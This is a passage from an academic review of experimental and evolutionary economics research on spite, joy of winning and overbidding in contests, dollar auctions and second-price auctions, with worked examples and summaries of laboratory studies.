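The argument about contests is closer to Verner's. It rests on the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, a way of behaving that a few deviators cannot displace once everyone has adopted it. Biologists first defined this for infinitely large populations. Schaffer's (1988) *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* extended it to finite ones, where a single deviator can noticeably affect how well everyone else does. In the finite version, a strategy is stable if nobody who departs from it ends up with more than the people who keep to it.

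If both players in a population of two spend 25 competing for a prize of 100, each earns 25 on average. If one player raises her spending to 50, she wins two thirds of the time and earns 66.7 − 50 = 16.7, while her rival wins one third of the time and earns 33.3 − 25 = 8.3. She earns less than before, so the move makes no sense if she cares only about profit, but she now earns twice as much as her rival. If the more successful behaviour spreads, through offspring or imitation, spending 50 will replace spending 25.

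The process stops when both players spend 50 and earn nothing on average. If one player then cut her spending to 25, she would earn 8.3 on average, but her rival would earn 16.7. If she instead raised it to 60, she would lose 5.5 and her rival only 4.5. Neither player can get ahead by spending more or less, and their combined spending equals the value of the prize.

In Leininger (2019), *Is it really Overdissipation?*, the stable strategy in a symmetric contest is also the equilibrium strategy of players who maximise their own payoff minus the average payoff of their rivals. This is the case α = 1, where each player's effort is V/n. Self-interested effort is (n − 1)/n times that amount. Selection by relative success leads to the higher effort even if no player feels malice.

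Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, showed that total spending can even exceed the prize when greater effort brings a more than proportionate advantage. Suppose each player's chance of winning is proportional to her effort raised to the power 1.5. For a prize of 100, two self-interested players each spend 37.5, but the evolutionarily stable amount is 75 each, so both lose 25 on average. Either could avoid the loss by spending nothing, but the other would then win for certain and earn 25, so the player who spent nothing would do worse than her rival.

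Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, objected that people would not reach such a position by imitating others, because the behaviour is not always individually rational. The objection is strong for people who choose their own actions and can leave a losing contest. It is weaker where the unsuccessful disappear and others replace them, or where staying out is impossible.

*Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation* (Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger, 2018) studies contests in which players do not know how many others will take part. If each of n potential players takes part with a fixed probability, stable effort is still n/(n − 1) times self-interested effort. If players must pay to enter and the probability of entering also evolves, they enter at least as often as self-interested players would, and total spending can exceed the prize even when extra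 effort brings diminishing returns.

### Why the effect fades in large populations

The result depends on how many people the deviator has to outdo. Suppose a thousand people meet in pairs, and each pair competes for a prize of 100. If one person raises her effort from 25 to 50, she still earns 16.7 and her opponent 8.3, but the other 998 people each earn 25. Her behaviour will not spread, because she earns more than her opponent but less than everyone else.

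Hurting an opponent improves a player's relative standing only as far as it lowers the population's average payoff. In a population of N people who meet in pairs, her opponent's payoff therefore counts against her own success with a weight of 1/(N − 1). The stable effort for a prize of 100 is then 25 × N/(N − 1), which is 50 for a population of two, 33.3 for four, 27.8 for ten and about 25.03 for a thousand. Schaffer found more generally that stable behaviour is more spiteful in smaller populations.

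How strongly selection favours spite depends on the number of competitors whose success is compared, whether they are animals, firms or trading programs. Selection only weakly favours spite in a two-player contest if thousands of similar contests are going on elsewhere. Two firms that dominate a market and drive each other out are much closer to the example in which both end up spending 50.

### Evolved preferences and evolved behaviour

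Selection may act on what people want instead of how much they spend. Suppose a player with an α of 1 meets a self-interested one, and each correctly anticipates the other's spending. She spends 44 and earns 22, while he spends 22 and earns 11. Both earn less than the 25 that two self-interested players would each earn, but in a population of two she has the advantage. *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict* (Konrad and Morath, 2011) cites earlier work by Eaton and Eswaran and by Leininger that found evolutionary foundations for spiteful preferences in contests between individuals.

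Konrad and Morath study two teams whose members decide separately how much to contribute. If a team wins, every member gets the same reward, including those who contributed nothing. A contribution hurts the other team, which improves the contributor's relative standing, but it also benefits team-mates who put nothing toward it. For teams of two and a reward of 100 per person, the stable contribution is 16.7 each, compared with 12.5 if members were self-interested.

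Different motives can produce this same contribution. In the two-person teams, people would contribute this much if they valued a team-mate's payoff at one third of their own and felt nothing about their opponents. They would also do so if they were indifferent to their team-mate and had a spite weight of one sixth towards each opponent. Konrad and Morath find a range of such combinations, in which more altruism within the team makes up for less spite towards the other team. Altruism towards team-mates is therefore another motive that we cannot distinguish from spite by looking at effort alone.

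Leininger proposed an explanation of the evolutionary result that does not require spite. In nature, he argues, a prize does not come from outside, so the losers must give up whatever the winner gains. With two players and a prize of 100, the winner gains 100 and the loser loses 100, so the difference between winning and losing is 200. A self-interested player competing for 200 spends 50. On this view, the two players in the stable outcome together spend 100, only half of what is at stake.

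This fits some political contests well. Leininger mentions protectionist policies that transfer income from one group to another, so a group that stays out of the fight still pays if it loses. It does not fit a laboratory contest where the experimenter provides the prize and a participant who spends nothing loses nothing. In that setting, 50 is still twice the self-interested amount, unless participants carry over habits from contests where losers lost more.

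### The dollar auction

Players in a Tullock contest spend their money without seeing what the other has spent, but in the dollar auction, which Martin Shubik described in 1971, they can respond to each other. Two people take turns bidding for a dollar, the higher bidder gets it, and both pay their last bid. Someone who has bid 5 cents and sees a bid of 10 can give up and lose 5 cents, or bid 15 and hope to gain 85. The same reasoning applies above a dollar, since someone who has bid 95 cents would rather pay $1.05 for the dollar than lose 95 cents. In experiments, the dollar often sells for much more than a dollar.

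Barry O'Neill showed in 1986 that this should not happen if both bidders have limited budgets, know each other's budgets and reason correctly. If each has $2.50 and bids rise in steps of 5 cents, the first bidder should open at 60 cents and the second should pass. Working backward from the end shows why. Anyone who has already bid $1.55 can jump to $2.50 and finish the auction, paying 95 cents more to win a dollar. A bidder at 60 cents can jump to $1.55 by the same calculation. So if the second bidder answers 60 cents with any bid up to 95 cents, the first will go to $1.55. The second would then have to add at least $1.55 to his own bid to reach $2.50, which is too much to pay for a dollar, so he should not bid at all.

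With equal budgets of b steps and a prize worth s steps, O'Neill's opening bid is one more than the remainder when b − 1 is divided by s − 1. Here b is 50 and s is 20, so the bid is 12 steps, or 60 cents.

Waniek, Niescieruk and colleagues (2015), in *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction*, asked what happens when a bidder follows this advice without realising that his opponent is spiteful. They use the same weights as Brandt and colleagues, so their dividing line of one half corresponds to α = 1. Suppose the bidder opens with 60 cents and his opponent has an α of 0.72. If she passes, he gains 40 cents. If she bids $1.55, he gives up and loses 60 cents, and she wins the dollar at a net loss of 55 cents. Her bid costs her 55 cents and leaves him a dollar worse off than if she had passed, which is worthwhile for anyone with an α above 0.55.

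If her α is above 1, she prefers to keep him bidding. She answers his 60 cents with 65, and he jumps to $1.55, expecting this to end the auction. She then bids her whole budget of $2.50, so he loses $1.55 and she loses $1.50. With larger budgets, she can repeat the small raises and increase both losses. A bidder who cares only about hurting her rival may do more damage with less money. With a budget of $2.00 against a richer opponent, she can make him pay $2.05 for the dollar, a loss of $1.05. If she were the richer one, he would open with 95 cents and give up as soon as she outbid him, losing only the 95 cents.

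These results depend on the victim not knowing about the other bidder's spite. In *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players*, Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2017) let both bidders know each other's spite. If both have an α of at least 1, the auction still escalates, and with budgets of $2.50 it ends with bids of $2.50 and $1.50. If only one does, the other usually doesn't bid, and the more spiteful bidder gets the dollar for 5 cents. If both are below 1, the auction usually stops after a single bid. For example, when both have an α of 0.72 and a budget of $2.50, an opening bid of 80 cents ends the auction.

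Joy of winning can make someone overpay in a dollar auction where mutual spite would keep both bidders out. If the same two spiteful people had budgets of $3.00, the lowest opening bid that would deter a reply would be $1.30. Neither wants to pay that for a dollar, and a smaller bid would invite retaliation, so neither bids. A joy of winning worth 72 cents makes a bidder willing to raise by the same amounts as an α of 0.72, so the deterring bid is again $1.30. But the dollar and the victory together are worth $1.72 to her, so she makes the bid.

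Bidders who escalate in the laboratory are not necessarily spiteful. Waniek and colleagues cite Leininger, who found equilibria with escalation when bidders choose at random between strategies, and Gabrielle Demange, who found that escalation can be rational when bidders are unsure of each other's strength. O'Neill's solution also requires several steps of backward reasoning, and the correct opening bid varies irregularly with the budgets, so people new to the game could easily make mistakes.

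## Auction experiments in which bidders know their rivals' values

Mistakes are also a leading explanation of overbidding in second-price auctions. In the first experiments that measured this overbidding, bidders didn't know each other's values. Later experimenters revealed the values to test whether people bid more when they know that doing so will hurt a rival.

### Overbidding when values are secret

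Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, compared second-price and English auctions in the laboratory. Each bidder knew what the object was worth to her, and a high value made it more likely that her rivals' values were high too. This correlation does not change the dominant strategy, but prices in the second-price auctions persistently exceeded the prediction, while prices in the English auctions were much closer to it.

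In Kagel and Levin's *Independent Private Value Auctions* (1993), business and economics students at the University of Houston bid in groups of five or ten for an object worth between $0 and $28.30 to each of them. Students bid more than 5 cents above their value 67 per cent of the time in groups of five and 58 per cent in groups of ten. Most other bids were within 5 cents of value. The average markup was about $1.08 and was nearly the same for high and low values.

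Kagel and Levin blame weak feedback for the overbidding, which rarely costs a bidder money. In the groups of five, winners lost money only a quarter of the time, so a bidder's chance of losing money in an auction was about 5 per cent. In the groups of ten, that chance was 2.6 per cent. A bidder who starts out believing that a higher bid improves her chances without much affecting the price will see that belief confirmed in most auctions. Only two of the 21 bidders settled on the dominant strategy for the last five auctions or more, and losing money did not lead the others to adopt it.

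Feedback is stronger in an English auction, and Kagel and Levin report that bidders in the 1987 experiment overbid for a few periods and then stuck to the dominant strategy. They also suspect that people think differently when naming a bid than when deciding whether to stay in at the current price.

The students in the 1993 experiment did respond to the rules. Some of them bid in third-price auctions, an artificial format in which the winner pays the third-highest bid and bidders should in theory bid above value. More than 80 per cent of the bids in these auctions were above value.

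Kagel and Levin considered spite and dismissed it because the markup did not depend on the bidder's value. In Morgan and colleagues' equilibrium, bidders with low values should overbid most. At a spite weight of 0.5, the markup in this experiment would have fallen from about $7 at a value of zero to nothing at a value of $28.30.

A fixed joy of winning predicts a flat markup, but Kagel and Levin rejected that explanation too. They argued that people who enjoy winning should stay in an English auction past their values, whereas bidders soon stop doing so. They acknowledged that this argument fails if winning is more enjoyable when the bids are sealed.

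### What a rival's value reveals about motives

In a second-price auction, a self-interested bidder's dominant strategy is to bid her own value, so knowing her rival's value doesn't help her. If she changes her bid when she learns his value, she must care about something besides her own profit or have misunderstood the auction.

A bidder who knows she will lose earns the same amount from any losing bid, so she might pick one carelessly. Experimenters therefore have to look at which bids people choose as well as how often they overbid.

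In the earlier example of two bidders who know each other's values, she values the item at 700 yen and he values it at 800. If both bid their values, he wins, pays 700 and earns 100. If she bids 790 instead, he earns only 10. Raising the price this way costs her nothing as long as he bids 800.

But he might bid 780 instead of 800, in which case she wins, pays 780 and loses 80. If she thinks there is a one in four chance of this, bidding 790 rather than 700 costs her 20 on average and costs him 92.5. Taking this risk to hurt him is worthwhile only if her spite weight is above about 0.22. If the chance is one in ten, a weight of 0.09 is enough.

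His bid of 780 may be retaliation. Against her bid of 790, it costs him the 10 he would otherwise have earned and costs her 80, so a spite weight of one eighth would justify it. Retaliating against a smaller overbid costs him more. If she bids 750 and he retaliates by bidding 740, he gives up 50 to make her lose 40. She can therefore expect him to tolerate a small overbid more readily than one close to his value.

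He has to choose his bid without seeing hers, so he can only retaliate against an overbid he expects. But bidding 780 costs him nothing if she bids 700 after all, because he still wins and pays 700.

### Overbidding by people who expect to lose

Andreoni, Che and Kim (2007), in *Asymmetric information about rivals’ types in standard auctions*, gave the same bidders more information in each successive auction. In each round, students bid in groups of four, and each student kept the same value for all three auctions. Values were between 0 and 100 tokens, with each token worth 8 cents. In the first auction, each bidder knew only her own value. Before the second, the experimenters divided the group into two pairs and told each bidder her partner's value. In the third, everyone knew all four values. Nobody learned the results until all three auctions were over, so bidders could not react to the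 outcome of one auction in the next.

Forty students took part in the second-price version, which lasted 30 rounds. The bidder with the lower value in each pair overbid 14 per cent of the time when she knew only her own value, and 32 per cent of the time once she knew that her partner's was higher. Among bidders with the higher value, the rate fell from 14 to 12 per cent. When some of them learned in the third auction that someone in the other pair had a still higher value, their rate rose from 10.2 to 28.5 per cent.

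These comparisons follow the same people with the same values, so they cannot reflect a tendency for people with low values to make more mistakes. Overbids also showed no consistent decline with practice. By contrast, when values were secret, underbids made up 8.8 per cent of all bids but only 2.5 per cent of those in the last ten rounds, as one would expect if people were correcting errors.

The size of the overbids is consistent with bidders wanting to hurt the winner. When a bidder with the second-highest known value overbid, she bid exactly one token less than the highest value 19 per cent of the time, and two to five tokens less another 17 per cent of the time. In the third auction, she bid about 0.2 tokens more for each extra token of the highest value. The two bidders with the lowest values, who were unlikely to set the price, showed no clear response to the highest value.

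After the experiment, Andreoni and colleagues asked the students whether they had ever bid more than their values and, if so, why. Of the 24 who said they had, half volunteered that they wanted to reduce the winner's earnings. The questionnaire had not suggested any reasons.

Andreoni and colleagues also argue that their data almost rule out joy of winning as a major cause, because 90 per cent of these overbids did not exceed the leader's value. That conclusion is too strong. If a dealer values a clock at 40 and would pay another 15 for the pleasure of winning, she bids 55, which is still below a leader's value of 70. Better evidence against a fixed joy of winning is that people overbid more after learning they were behind, and that many chose the figure just below the leader's value.

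Carelessness probably explains some of the increase. Among bidders who did not have the highest value, underbidding also rose, from 9 per cent when values were secret to 17 per cent when everyone knew them. Bidders who know they will not win seem to take less care to avoid bidding above or below their own value. But carelessness would not have produced the cluster of bids one token below the leader's value.

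Another 40 students took part in a first-price version, where a losing bid does not set the price. When they knew all the values, the bidder with the second-highest value overbid only 8 per cent of the time. Overbidding was also riskier for her in this version, because the bidder with the highest value usually bid close to the second-highest value, so a bid slightly above her own value could have won at a loss.

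In the second-price auctions, the average price rose from 56.3 tokens when values were secret to 60.7 when everyone knew them, though theory predicted about 56.5 in both cases. The highest-value bidder also lost more often, in 14.5 per cent of auctions compared with 9.6 per cent when values were secret.

Nishimura and colleagues found a similar difference between weaker and stronger bidders in *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions*. They recruited 84 economics undergraduates at Shinshu University in Japan to bid in pairs. In each auction of the known-values treatment, they randomly assigned one bidder a value of 700 yen and the other a value of 800. In the sealed-bid version, the weaker bidder bid above her value 47 per cent of the time and the stronger bidder 20 per cent of the time.

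However, the averages do not show the same difference, because a few people made extremely low bids. Some of these bids were attempts at collusion, in which one bidder gives the other a bargain and hopes for the same in return.

### Close rivals and much stronger rivals

Cooper and Fang ran two-person second-price auctions in which bidders received a noisy signal of the rival's value, either free or for a price. The signal changed how strong a bidder thought her rival was, but she still didn't know exactly how far she could safely raise her bid.

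A spiteful bidder has good reason to overbid against a rival with a much higher value, because the rival has a large surplus to lose and will probably still win. A bidder who wants to win has more reason to overbid against a rival whose value is close to her own, since a slightly higher bid might be enough.

In their 2006 working paper, Cooper and Fang reported that bidders were much more likely to overbid when they thought their rival's value was similar to their own, but less likely to overbid by a large amount. They concluded that a modified joy of winning explained this pattern better than spite did. The usual version, in which winning adds a fixed sum to a bidder's value, would lead the bidder to bid the same against every rival. Neither motive explained all the data, and they concluded that bounded rationality, meaning limits on how well people reason, also played an important part.

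In the version published in the *Economic Journal* in 2008, Cooper and Fang still attributed small and medium overbids to a modified joy of winning, because these were more common against rivals who seemed similar. But they now described large overbids, which were more common against rivals who seemed much stronger, as consistent with spite.

Bartling and Netzer cite Cooper and Fang's experiment, along with those of Andreoni and colleagues and Nishimura and colleagues, as evidence of a spite motive. That is fair for the large overbids but omits Cooper and Fang's explanation for the rest. Nishimura and colleagues describe the experiment more accurately, as consistent with both spite and joy of winning.

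The small overbids may come from confusion rather than a taste for winning. Kagel and Levin described the illusion that a higher bid improves the chance of winning at little cost. This illusion is most tempting when the rival's value is close to the bidder's own, so a confused bidder who wants only money could behave much like someone who enjoys winning.

This experiment is harder to reconcile with that of Andreoni and colleagues, where people overbid more after learning that a rival was ahead. The precision of the information may explain part of the difference. A bidder who knows that the leader's value is 70 can bid 69 and be fairly sure of losing. A bidder with a noisy signal cannot aim so precisely, and if the signal suggests a close contest, she may think mainly about winning. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments also used different numbers of bidders.

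### Retaliation by the stronger bidder

In Nishimura and colleagues' model, a bidder becomes more spiteful the more his rival's bid threatens his profit. They expected this to matter most in an ascending auction, their version of the English auction. In a numerical example, the two bidders' values are 700 and 800. Once the price in the ascending auction passes 700, the stronger bidder can see that his rival is overbidding and can drop out to leave her with a loss. The highest equilibrium price is 740 in the ascending auction, compared with 750 in a sealed-bid auction. With only two bidders, a model of spite without retaliation predicts no difference between the two formats.

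The results depend on what counts as an overbid. Weaker bidders bid at least 750 more often in the sealed-bid auction (about 34 per cent of the time) than in the ascending one (22 per cent), as the retaliation model predicts. But they bid above 700 slightly more often in the ascending auction (58 per cent against 49 per cent, on the same estimate). Average prices did not differ significantly between the formats. A difference appeared only when Nishimura and colleagues excluded prices of 710 or less, which left about a third of the auctions. Among these, sealed-bid prices were 11 yen higher.

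Fear of retaliation could explain why large overbids were rarer in the ascending auction, but bidders may also have disliked watching the price climb while they risked winning at a loss. Whether stronger bidders lowered their bids is a more direct test of retaliation. Nishimura and colleagues compared the known-values treatment with one in which each bidder's value was secret and equally likely to be any whole number of yen from 500 to 800. If stronger bidders retaliate, they should bid less relative to their values when they know that their rival is weaker, but their bids were not significantly lower.

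The same comparison for weaker bidders showed no significant increase across the whole sample, but an increase of 25 yen among the 39 people who overbid at least half the time when they knew they had the lower value. This is weak evidence, because Nishimura and colleagues selected these people for overbidding in the same situation they were testing.

Some stronger bidders may still have retaliated. In the sealed-bid auctions with known values, stronger bidders underbid more often than they overbid. One pair that met repeatedly may be an example: the stronger bidder bid well below value, and the weaker one won twice. But stronger bidders also had other reasons to bid low. Prices were about 29 yen lower when the same two people kept meeting, which looks more like collusion than retaliation.

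Early exits from the ascending auction are no clearer. The stronger bidder dropped out first in about 10 per cent of auctions with known values and in 8 per cent of those with secret values, where that bidder could not have known that the weaker one was overbidding. In some of those auctions the two bidders probably had nearly equal values, so a small error would have been enough to make the stronger one drop out first.

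Andreoni and colleagues found that underbidding by the highest-value bidder rose from 8 per cent when values were secret to 15 per cent when everyone knew them. They noted that bidders might bid below their value to defend against spiteful rivals, but they could not test this. Underbidding rose by about as much among the other bidders, who had no such reason to underbid, so the increase is poor evidence that the highest-value bidders were retaliating.

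### Raising the price without risk

Even a bidder who knows her rival's value cannot be certain of his bid. Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, removed that uncertainty by revealing the highest bid. Forty-eight students at Maastricht University took part in 16 auctions in groups of three. Each student submitted an initial bid, learned the highest initial bid in her group, and then submitted a final bid, which could not be lower than her initial one. The highest final bidder won and paid the second-highest final bid.

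The losers could buy an identical item at a fixed price afterwards. This gave bidders a reason to stop competing when the auction price became too high, so Kimbrough and Reiss could observe what bidders did when they were not trying to win.

Suppose a student's initial bid is 60 and the highest is 100. Kimbrough and Reiss classify a final bid of 60 as non-spiteful and any final bid from 61 to 99 as spiteful. A bid of 99 is maximally spiteful because it is the most she can bid without a chance of winning. They score each choice by dividing the increase in her bid by the largest safe increase, here 39. Staying at 60 scores 0, bidding 80 scores about 0.5 and bidding 99 scores 1.

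This, too, raises the price at no cost to the bidder. With three bidders, a modest increase may not affect the price, because the third person may have bid more, but a maximally spiteful bid will. The winner could not tell whether someone had raised the price in the final round or had bid high from the start, so the students had no basis for retaliation.

Of the 768 final bids, 383 were below the highest initial bid and so gave the student a safe opportunity to raise the price. Nearly 70 per cent of the scores were either 0 or 1. A student's score did not vary significantly with the amount of harm she could do, her gender, or the fixed price at which losers could buy.

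If students had chosen at random among bids that could not win, the scores would have been spread more evenly. Kimbrough and Reiss also considered whether students were raising their final bids to their own values or to the later fixed price, but neither explained the bids.

Students differed greatly. Of the 45 who had at least one opportunity to raise the price, five raised it as far as they safely could every time and six never raised it. Thirteen chose the maximum at least half the time, and 14 left their bids unchanged at least half the time.

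Kimbrough and Reiss describe 73.3 per cent of the students as consistent, but they tested only for a trend over time. A student who switched at random between doing nothing and doing the most harm would usually count as consistent. The 11 students who made the same extreme choice at every opportunity are better evidence of a stable disposition. Of the 12 who did show a trend, 10 became more spiteful during the experiment.

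The students in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment varied in a similar way. When they had the second-highest known value, eight of the 40 never overbid and 11 overbid at least half the time. One of the 11 overbid 70 per cent of the time and nearly always bid exactly one token below the leader's value. Others overbid just as often but scattered their bids widely, which looks more like error than spite. A group's average spite weight would therefore describe few of its members.

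### How much people would pay to hurt a rival

Across the experiments, some people push up the price when they expect to lose, but many others do not, even when it would cost them nothing. The results differ on how much people overbid when they know nothing about their rivals.

| Experiment | Bidder's position in a second-price auction | Share of bids above value |
|---|---|---|
| Kagel and Levin | One of five, values secret | 67% |
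| Kagel and Levin | One of ten, values secret | 58% |
| Andreoni and colleagues | One of four, values secret | 14.5% |
| Andreoni and colleagues | Knows that her partner's value is higher | 32% |
| Nishimura and colleagues | Weaker of two, values secret | 40% |
| Nishimura and colleagues | Weaker of two, values known | 47% |
| Nishimura and colleagues | Stronger of two, values known | 20% |

The 40 per cent figure exaggerates overbidding in Nishimura and colleagues' experiment. Bids had to be multiples of 10 yen but values did not, so most people had to round up or down, and their bids averaged within one per cent of value. The difference between the Houston students and the other two groups is real and has no obvious single cause. Nishimura and colleagues gave participants payoff tables explaining the auction, which may have prevented some mistakes. If so, instructions can affect bids more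 than any motive does when bidders don't know their rivals' values.

The effect of information also helps show how strong bidders' spite is. When values are secret, a bidder who puts any weight on spite should bid more than her value, but 77 per cent of bids in Andreoni and colleagues' first auction were equal to the bidder's value. Many of the people who overbid later did so only after learning that a rival's value was higher, which made overbidding much safer.

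Overbidding carried some risk because the leader sometimes bid below his value. Suppose a bidder with a value of 60 bids 79 against a leader with a value of 80, and there is a 15 per cent chance that he has bid only 70. Her bid costs her 1.5 tokens on average and costs him about 19, so a spite weight of 0.08 is enough to justify it. Most of the overbidding in these experiments is therefore consistent with very weak spite, or with a willingness to hurt a rival only when doing so costs nothing.

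However, someone who bids truthfully when values are secret may still have a spite weight above zero. At a weight of 0.1, a bidder with a value of 40 should bid 45, but if her rivals bid truthfully, bidding the extra 5 tokens would bring her satisfaction worth less than a cent. She could easily overlook such a small gain and still notice the opportunity for spite when the leader's value appeared on her screen.

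## Contest experiments

People in contests overspend even though, unlike losing bidders in a second-price auction, they cannot hurt a rival for free. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, credits Millner and Pratt (1989) with first reporting this. In his 2013 review, he put overspending in Tullock contests at 72 per cent. In typical data, almost 80 per cent of participants spend more than the equilibrium amount, so the overspending is not due to a few reckless players.

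In *Strategic Thinking in Contests*, Bruner, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 188 students at Appalachian State University compete once, in pairs, for a prize of 8 tokens. Each student had 10 tokens, worth 50 cents each, to spend or keep. In equilibrium each would spend 2, but they spent 4.0 on average, so a typical pair spent as much as the prize was worth. Individual bids ranged from 0 to 10, and anyone who bid more than 8 would lose money even if they won.

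Wrong guesses about the rival cannot explain this, because no belief about the rival's spending makes spending more than 2 the most profitable choice. The students expected their rivals to spend 3.9 on average, and the most profitable reply to that is 2. Against a rival who spends 6, it is 1. Spite alone could justify spending 10 only if its weight were about 4, and joy of winning alone could do so only if victory were worth about 32 tokens, or $16.

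The pattern is different in all-pay auctions. In *Experimental Research on Contests*, a later review with the same title as Sheremeta's, Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024) report overbidding in groups of more than two but not necessarily in pairs. Spite and joy of winning should both raise bids in pairs too, where an α of 0.72 would raise the average bid for a prize of 100 from the standard prediction of 50 to 86.

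Random error fits better. Someone who picked a bid from 0 to 100 at random would average 50, which is also the equilibrium average for pairs, so her mistakes would not show up in that average. With four players, the equilibrium average drops to 25, so her average would be twice the prediction. But in several all-pay experiments, including one by Gneezy and Smorodinsky in 2006, bids bunched near the top and bottom of the range, which purely random choice would not produce.

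### Contests for a prize worth nothing

In 2010, Sheremeta introduced the contest for a worthless prize, a simple way to look for joy of winning without spite. People compete for a money prize and then again for no prize.

Bruner and colleagues report that more than 40 per cent of people spent something in experiments where the prize was worth nothing. Those who spent more in these contests also spent more when there was money to win.

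People may pay to win nothing for reasons other than a desire to win. An experimenter who hands out tokens and announces a contest seems to be inviting people to compete, and some may go along with it. Others may be bored, or may treat the tokens as play money because they received them only minutes earlier. These explanations also fit the correlation between the two contests, since someone careless with tokens in one will probably be careless in the other.

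Bruner and colleagues ran their own contest with no prize. The students received 5 tokens, again worth 50 cents each, and bid 0.59 of a token on average, or about 30 cents. Since they could bid only whole tokens, at least 41 per cent must have bid nothing. Boredom is a weaker explanation here, because each student made this choice only once. Nobody learned the result until the session was over, so winning brought no immediate satisfaction.

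If joy of winning is a fixed sum, an average bid of 0.59 tokens for a prize worth nothing implies that winning itself was worth about 2.4 tokens. That would add 0.59 tokens to equilibrium spending on the real prize, less than a third of the 2.0 tokens that students overspent. A fixed sum also implies that a student who bid one more token for the worthless prize should have bid roughly one more for the real one. The actual difference was between 0.13 and 0.19 tokens, depending on which other traits the analysis included, and neither figure was statistically significant. A single choice is a noisy measure of the taste for winning, which would weaken the relationship, but probably not by this much. Sheremeta had already found that the correlation was no longer statistically significant once he included other predictors.

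People may enjoy winning only when there is something to win. Bruner and colleagues looked for signs of this kind of enjoyment in messages the students wrote. After the individual contest, they paired students into teams that each made one joint bid. Each student suggested a bid and sent a message to persuade her partner. Two research assistants then sorted the messages by the reasons the students gave.

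Students whose messages emphasized winning had bid about 1.9 tokens more than others in the individual contest, even after controlling for their bids in the contest with no prize. They also suggested team bids about 2.4 tokens higher. An emphasis on winning was the strongest consistent predictor in the study.

But the category does not distinguish students who love winning from students who forgot that tokens are worth money. The assistants used it for messages that focused on winning and ignored the cost, such as "the more tokens we have the bigger a chance we have of winning". The category was also small, with 22 of the 188 messages according to one assistant and 29 according to the other. Even if all of these students overspent for the joy of winning, they would account for only about an eighth of the average excess.

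### Relative payoff

Fonseca (2007), in *An experimental investigation of asymmetric contests*, examined whether a concern for relative payoff could explain how much people spend. In his basic treatment, students at Royal Holloway in England competed for a prize of 200 points in each of 30 rounds, with a new random opponent each time. They received 300 points a round, and 1,000 points were worth £1. In equilibrium, each player spends 50 points. The students spent an average of 120 in the first ten rounds, 95 in the next ten and 85 in the last ten.

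Fonseca compared these amounts with Fehr and Schmidt's model, in which people dislike earning less than others and may also dislike earning more. Suppose a player who is behind feels each point of the gap as a loss of e points. An extra point of her own is then worth 1 + e to her, because it also narrows the gap, and taking a point from her rival is worth e. Her spite weight is therefore e/(1 + e), which is always below 1. Neither player will spend more than 100 in equilibrium, however envious they both are.

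In the last ten rounds, about a quarter of bids were above 100. Fonseca calculated that if his students were as envious as people in an earlier study by Blanco and colleagues, 84 per cent of bids would fall between 41 and 100, but only 57 per cent did. Envy could explain some moderate overspending, though Fonseca's design did not let him measure how envious his own students were.

In another treatment, one player chose first and the other saw the amount before responding. If the first player spends 80, a self-interested second player should spend about 46, and one with a spite weight of 1 should spend about 99. Most second players either outspent the first or dropped out.

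Spite or joy of winning could explain outspending the first player, but not dropping out. A second player who spends nothing against a bid of 80 gives up an average profit of 27 points and raises her rival's from about 47 to 120. Sheremeta cites another experiment, by Vogt and colleagues, in which second players often tried to equalize the chances of winning. Rivalry could explain this, but so could fairness or imitation.

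When Mago and colleagues showed players photographs of their opponents, spending fell but stayed above the equilibrium. They argue that the photographs made players more considerate by reducing the social distance between them. A fixed joy of winning does not predict this drop in spending, and if people enjoy being seen to win, the photographs should have increased spending.

This is good evidence that feelings about a rival affect effort, but it does not show that anonymous players are spiteful. They may be indifferent to strangers and become kinder when they see a face, in which case something else must cause the overspending among anonymous players. The photographs may also have made people feel watched.

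Mago and colleagues also told some players how much the others had spent. This did not change average spending, but players' spending became more alike. Someone unsure how much to spend might well follow the others. People who wanted to come out ahead could also use the information, but they would have no obvious reason to spend similar amounts.

### Budgets

A player's budget should not affect her spending in a Tullock contest, as long as she can afford the equilibrium amount. This is true for self-interested players and in the standard models of spite and joy of winning, where the equilibrium amounts are higher.

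Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam tested how budgets affect contest spending in *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict* (2019). Students at the University of East Anglia competed for a prize of 180 tokens in groups of three that stayed together for 25 rounds. Equilibrium spending was 40 tokens each. Students spent an average of 46 tokens a round when their budget was 90, 70 when it was 180, and 46 when it was 540. At the 540-token budget, average spending was not significantly above the equilibrium.

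Random mistakes could explain why spending rose between the first two budgets, since a larger budget leaves more room to overspend. Any motive could also explain the rise, because the smallest budget prevented large bids. In the group with 180 tokens, 29 per cent of bids were above 90, which was impossible with the smallest budget. But if mistakes were the main cause, spending should have risen further with a budget of 540 tokens, whereas it fell by a third.

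Baik and colleagues suspected that people with a large budget felt richer and so cared less about the prize. To test this, they gave another group a budget of 180 tokens and a single payment of 360 tokens, worth £10.80, that could not be used in the contest. These students spent 47 tokens on average, almost the same as those with a budget of 540. Neither spite nor joy of winning explains why receiving £10.80 would make people spend a third less in the contest.

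The result also counts against a simple version of the play-money objection, in which people gamble freely with money they have just received. If that were so, the students given the most money should have spent the most. The students' measured attitudes to risk did not predict their bids, which weakens the wealth explanation because it depends on risk aversion. The pattern itself is probably real, since Chowdhury and Moffatt found a similar rise and fall when they compared 39 experiments in 2017.

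### Group size and shared prizes

Lim, Matros and Turocy, in a 2014 experiment cited by Chowdhury and colleagues, varied the number of players and attributed overbidding to bounded rationality. Varying group size helps distinguish mistakes from motives because the two would affect overspending differently as groups grow. Someone who picked any amount up to the prize at random would overspend on average by 100 per cent in a pair and 167 per cent in a group of four. With spite or a fixed joy of winning, the percentage would stay the same or shrink.

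If the amount players spend beyond what self-interested players would spend grows with the size of the group, this suggests that they are making mistakes, unless people enjoy beating three rivals more than beating one. Sheremeta reports that total spending rises with the number of players, but this doesn't show that the excess grows, because self-interested players would also spend more in total.

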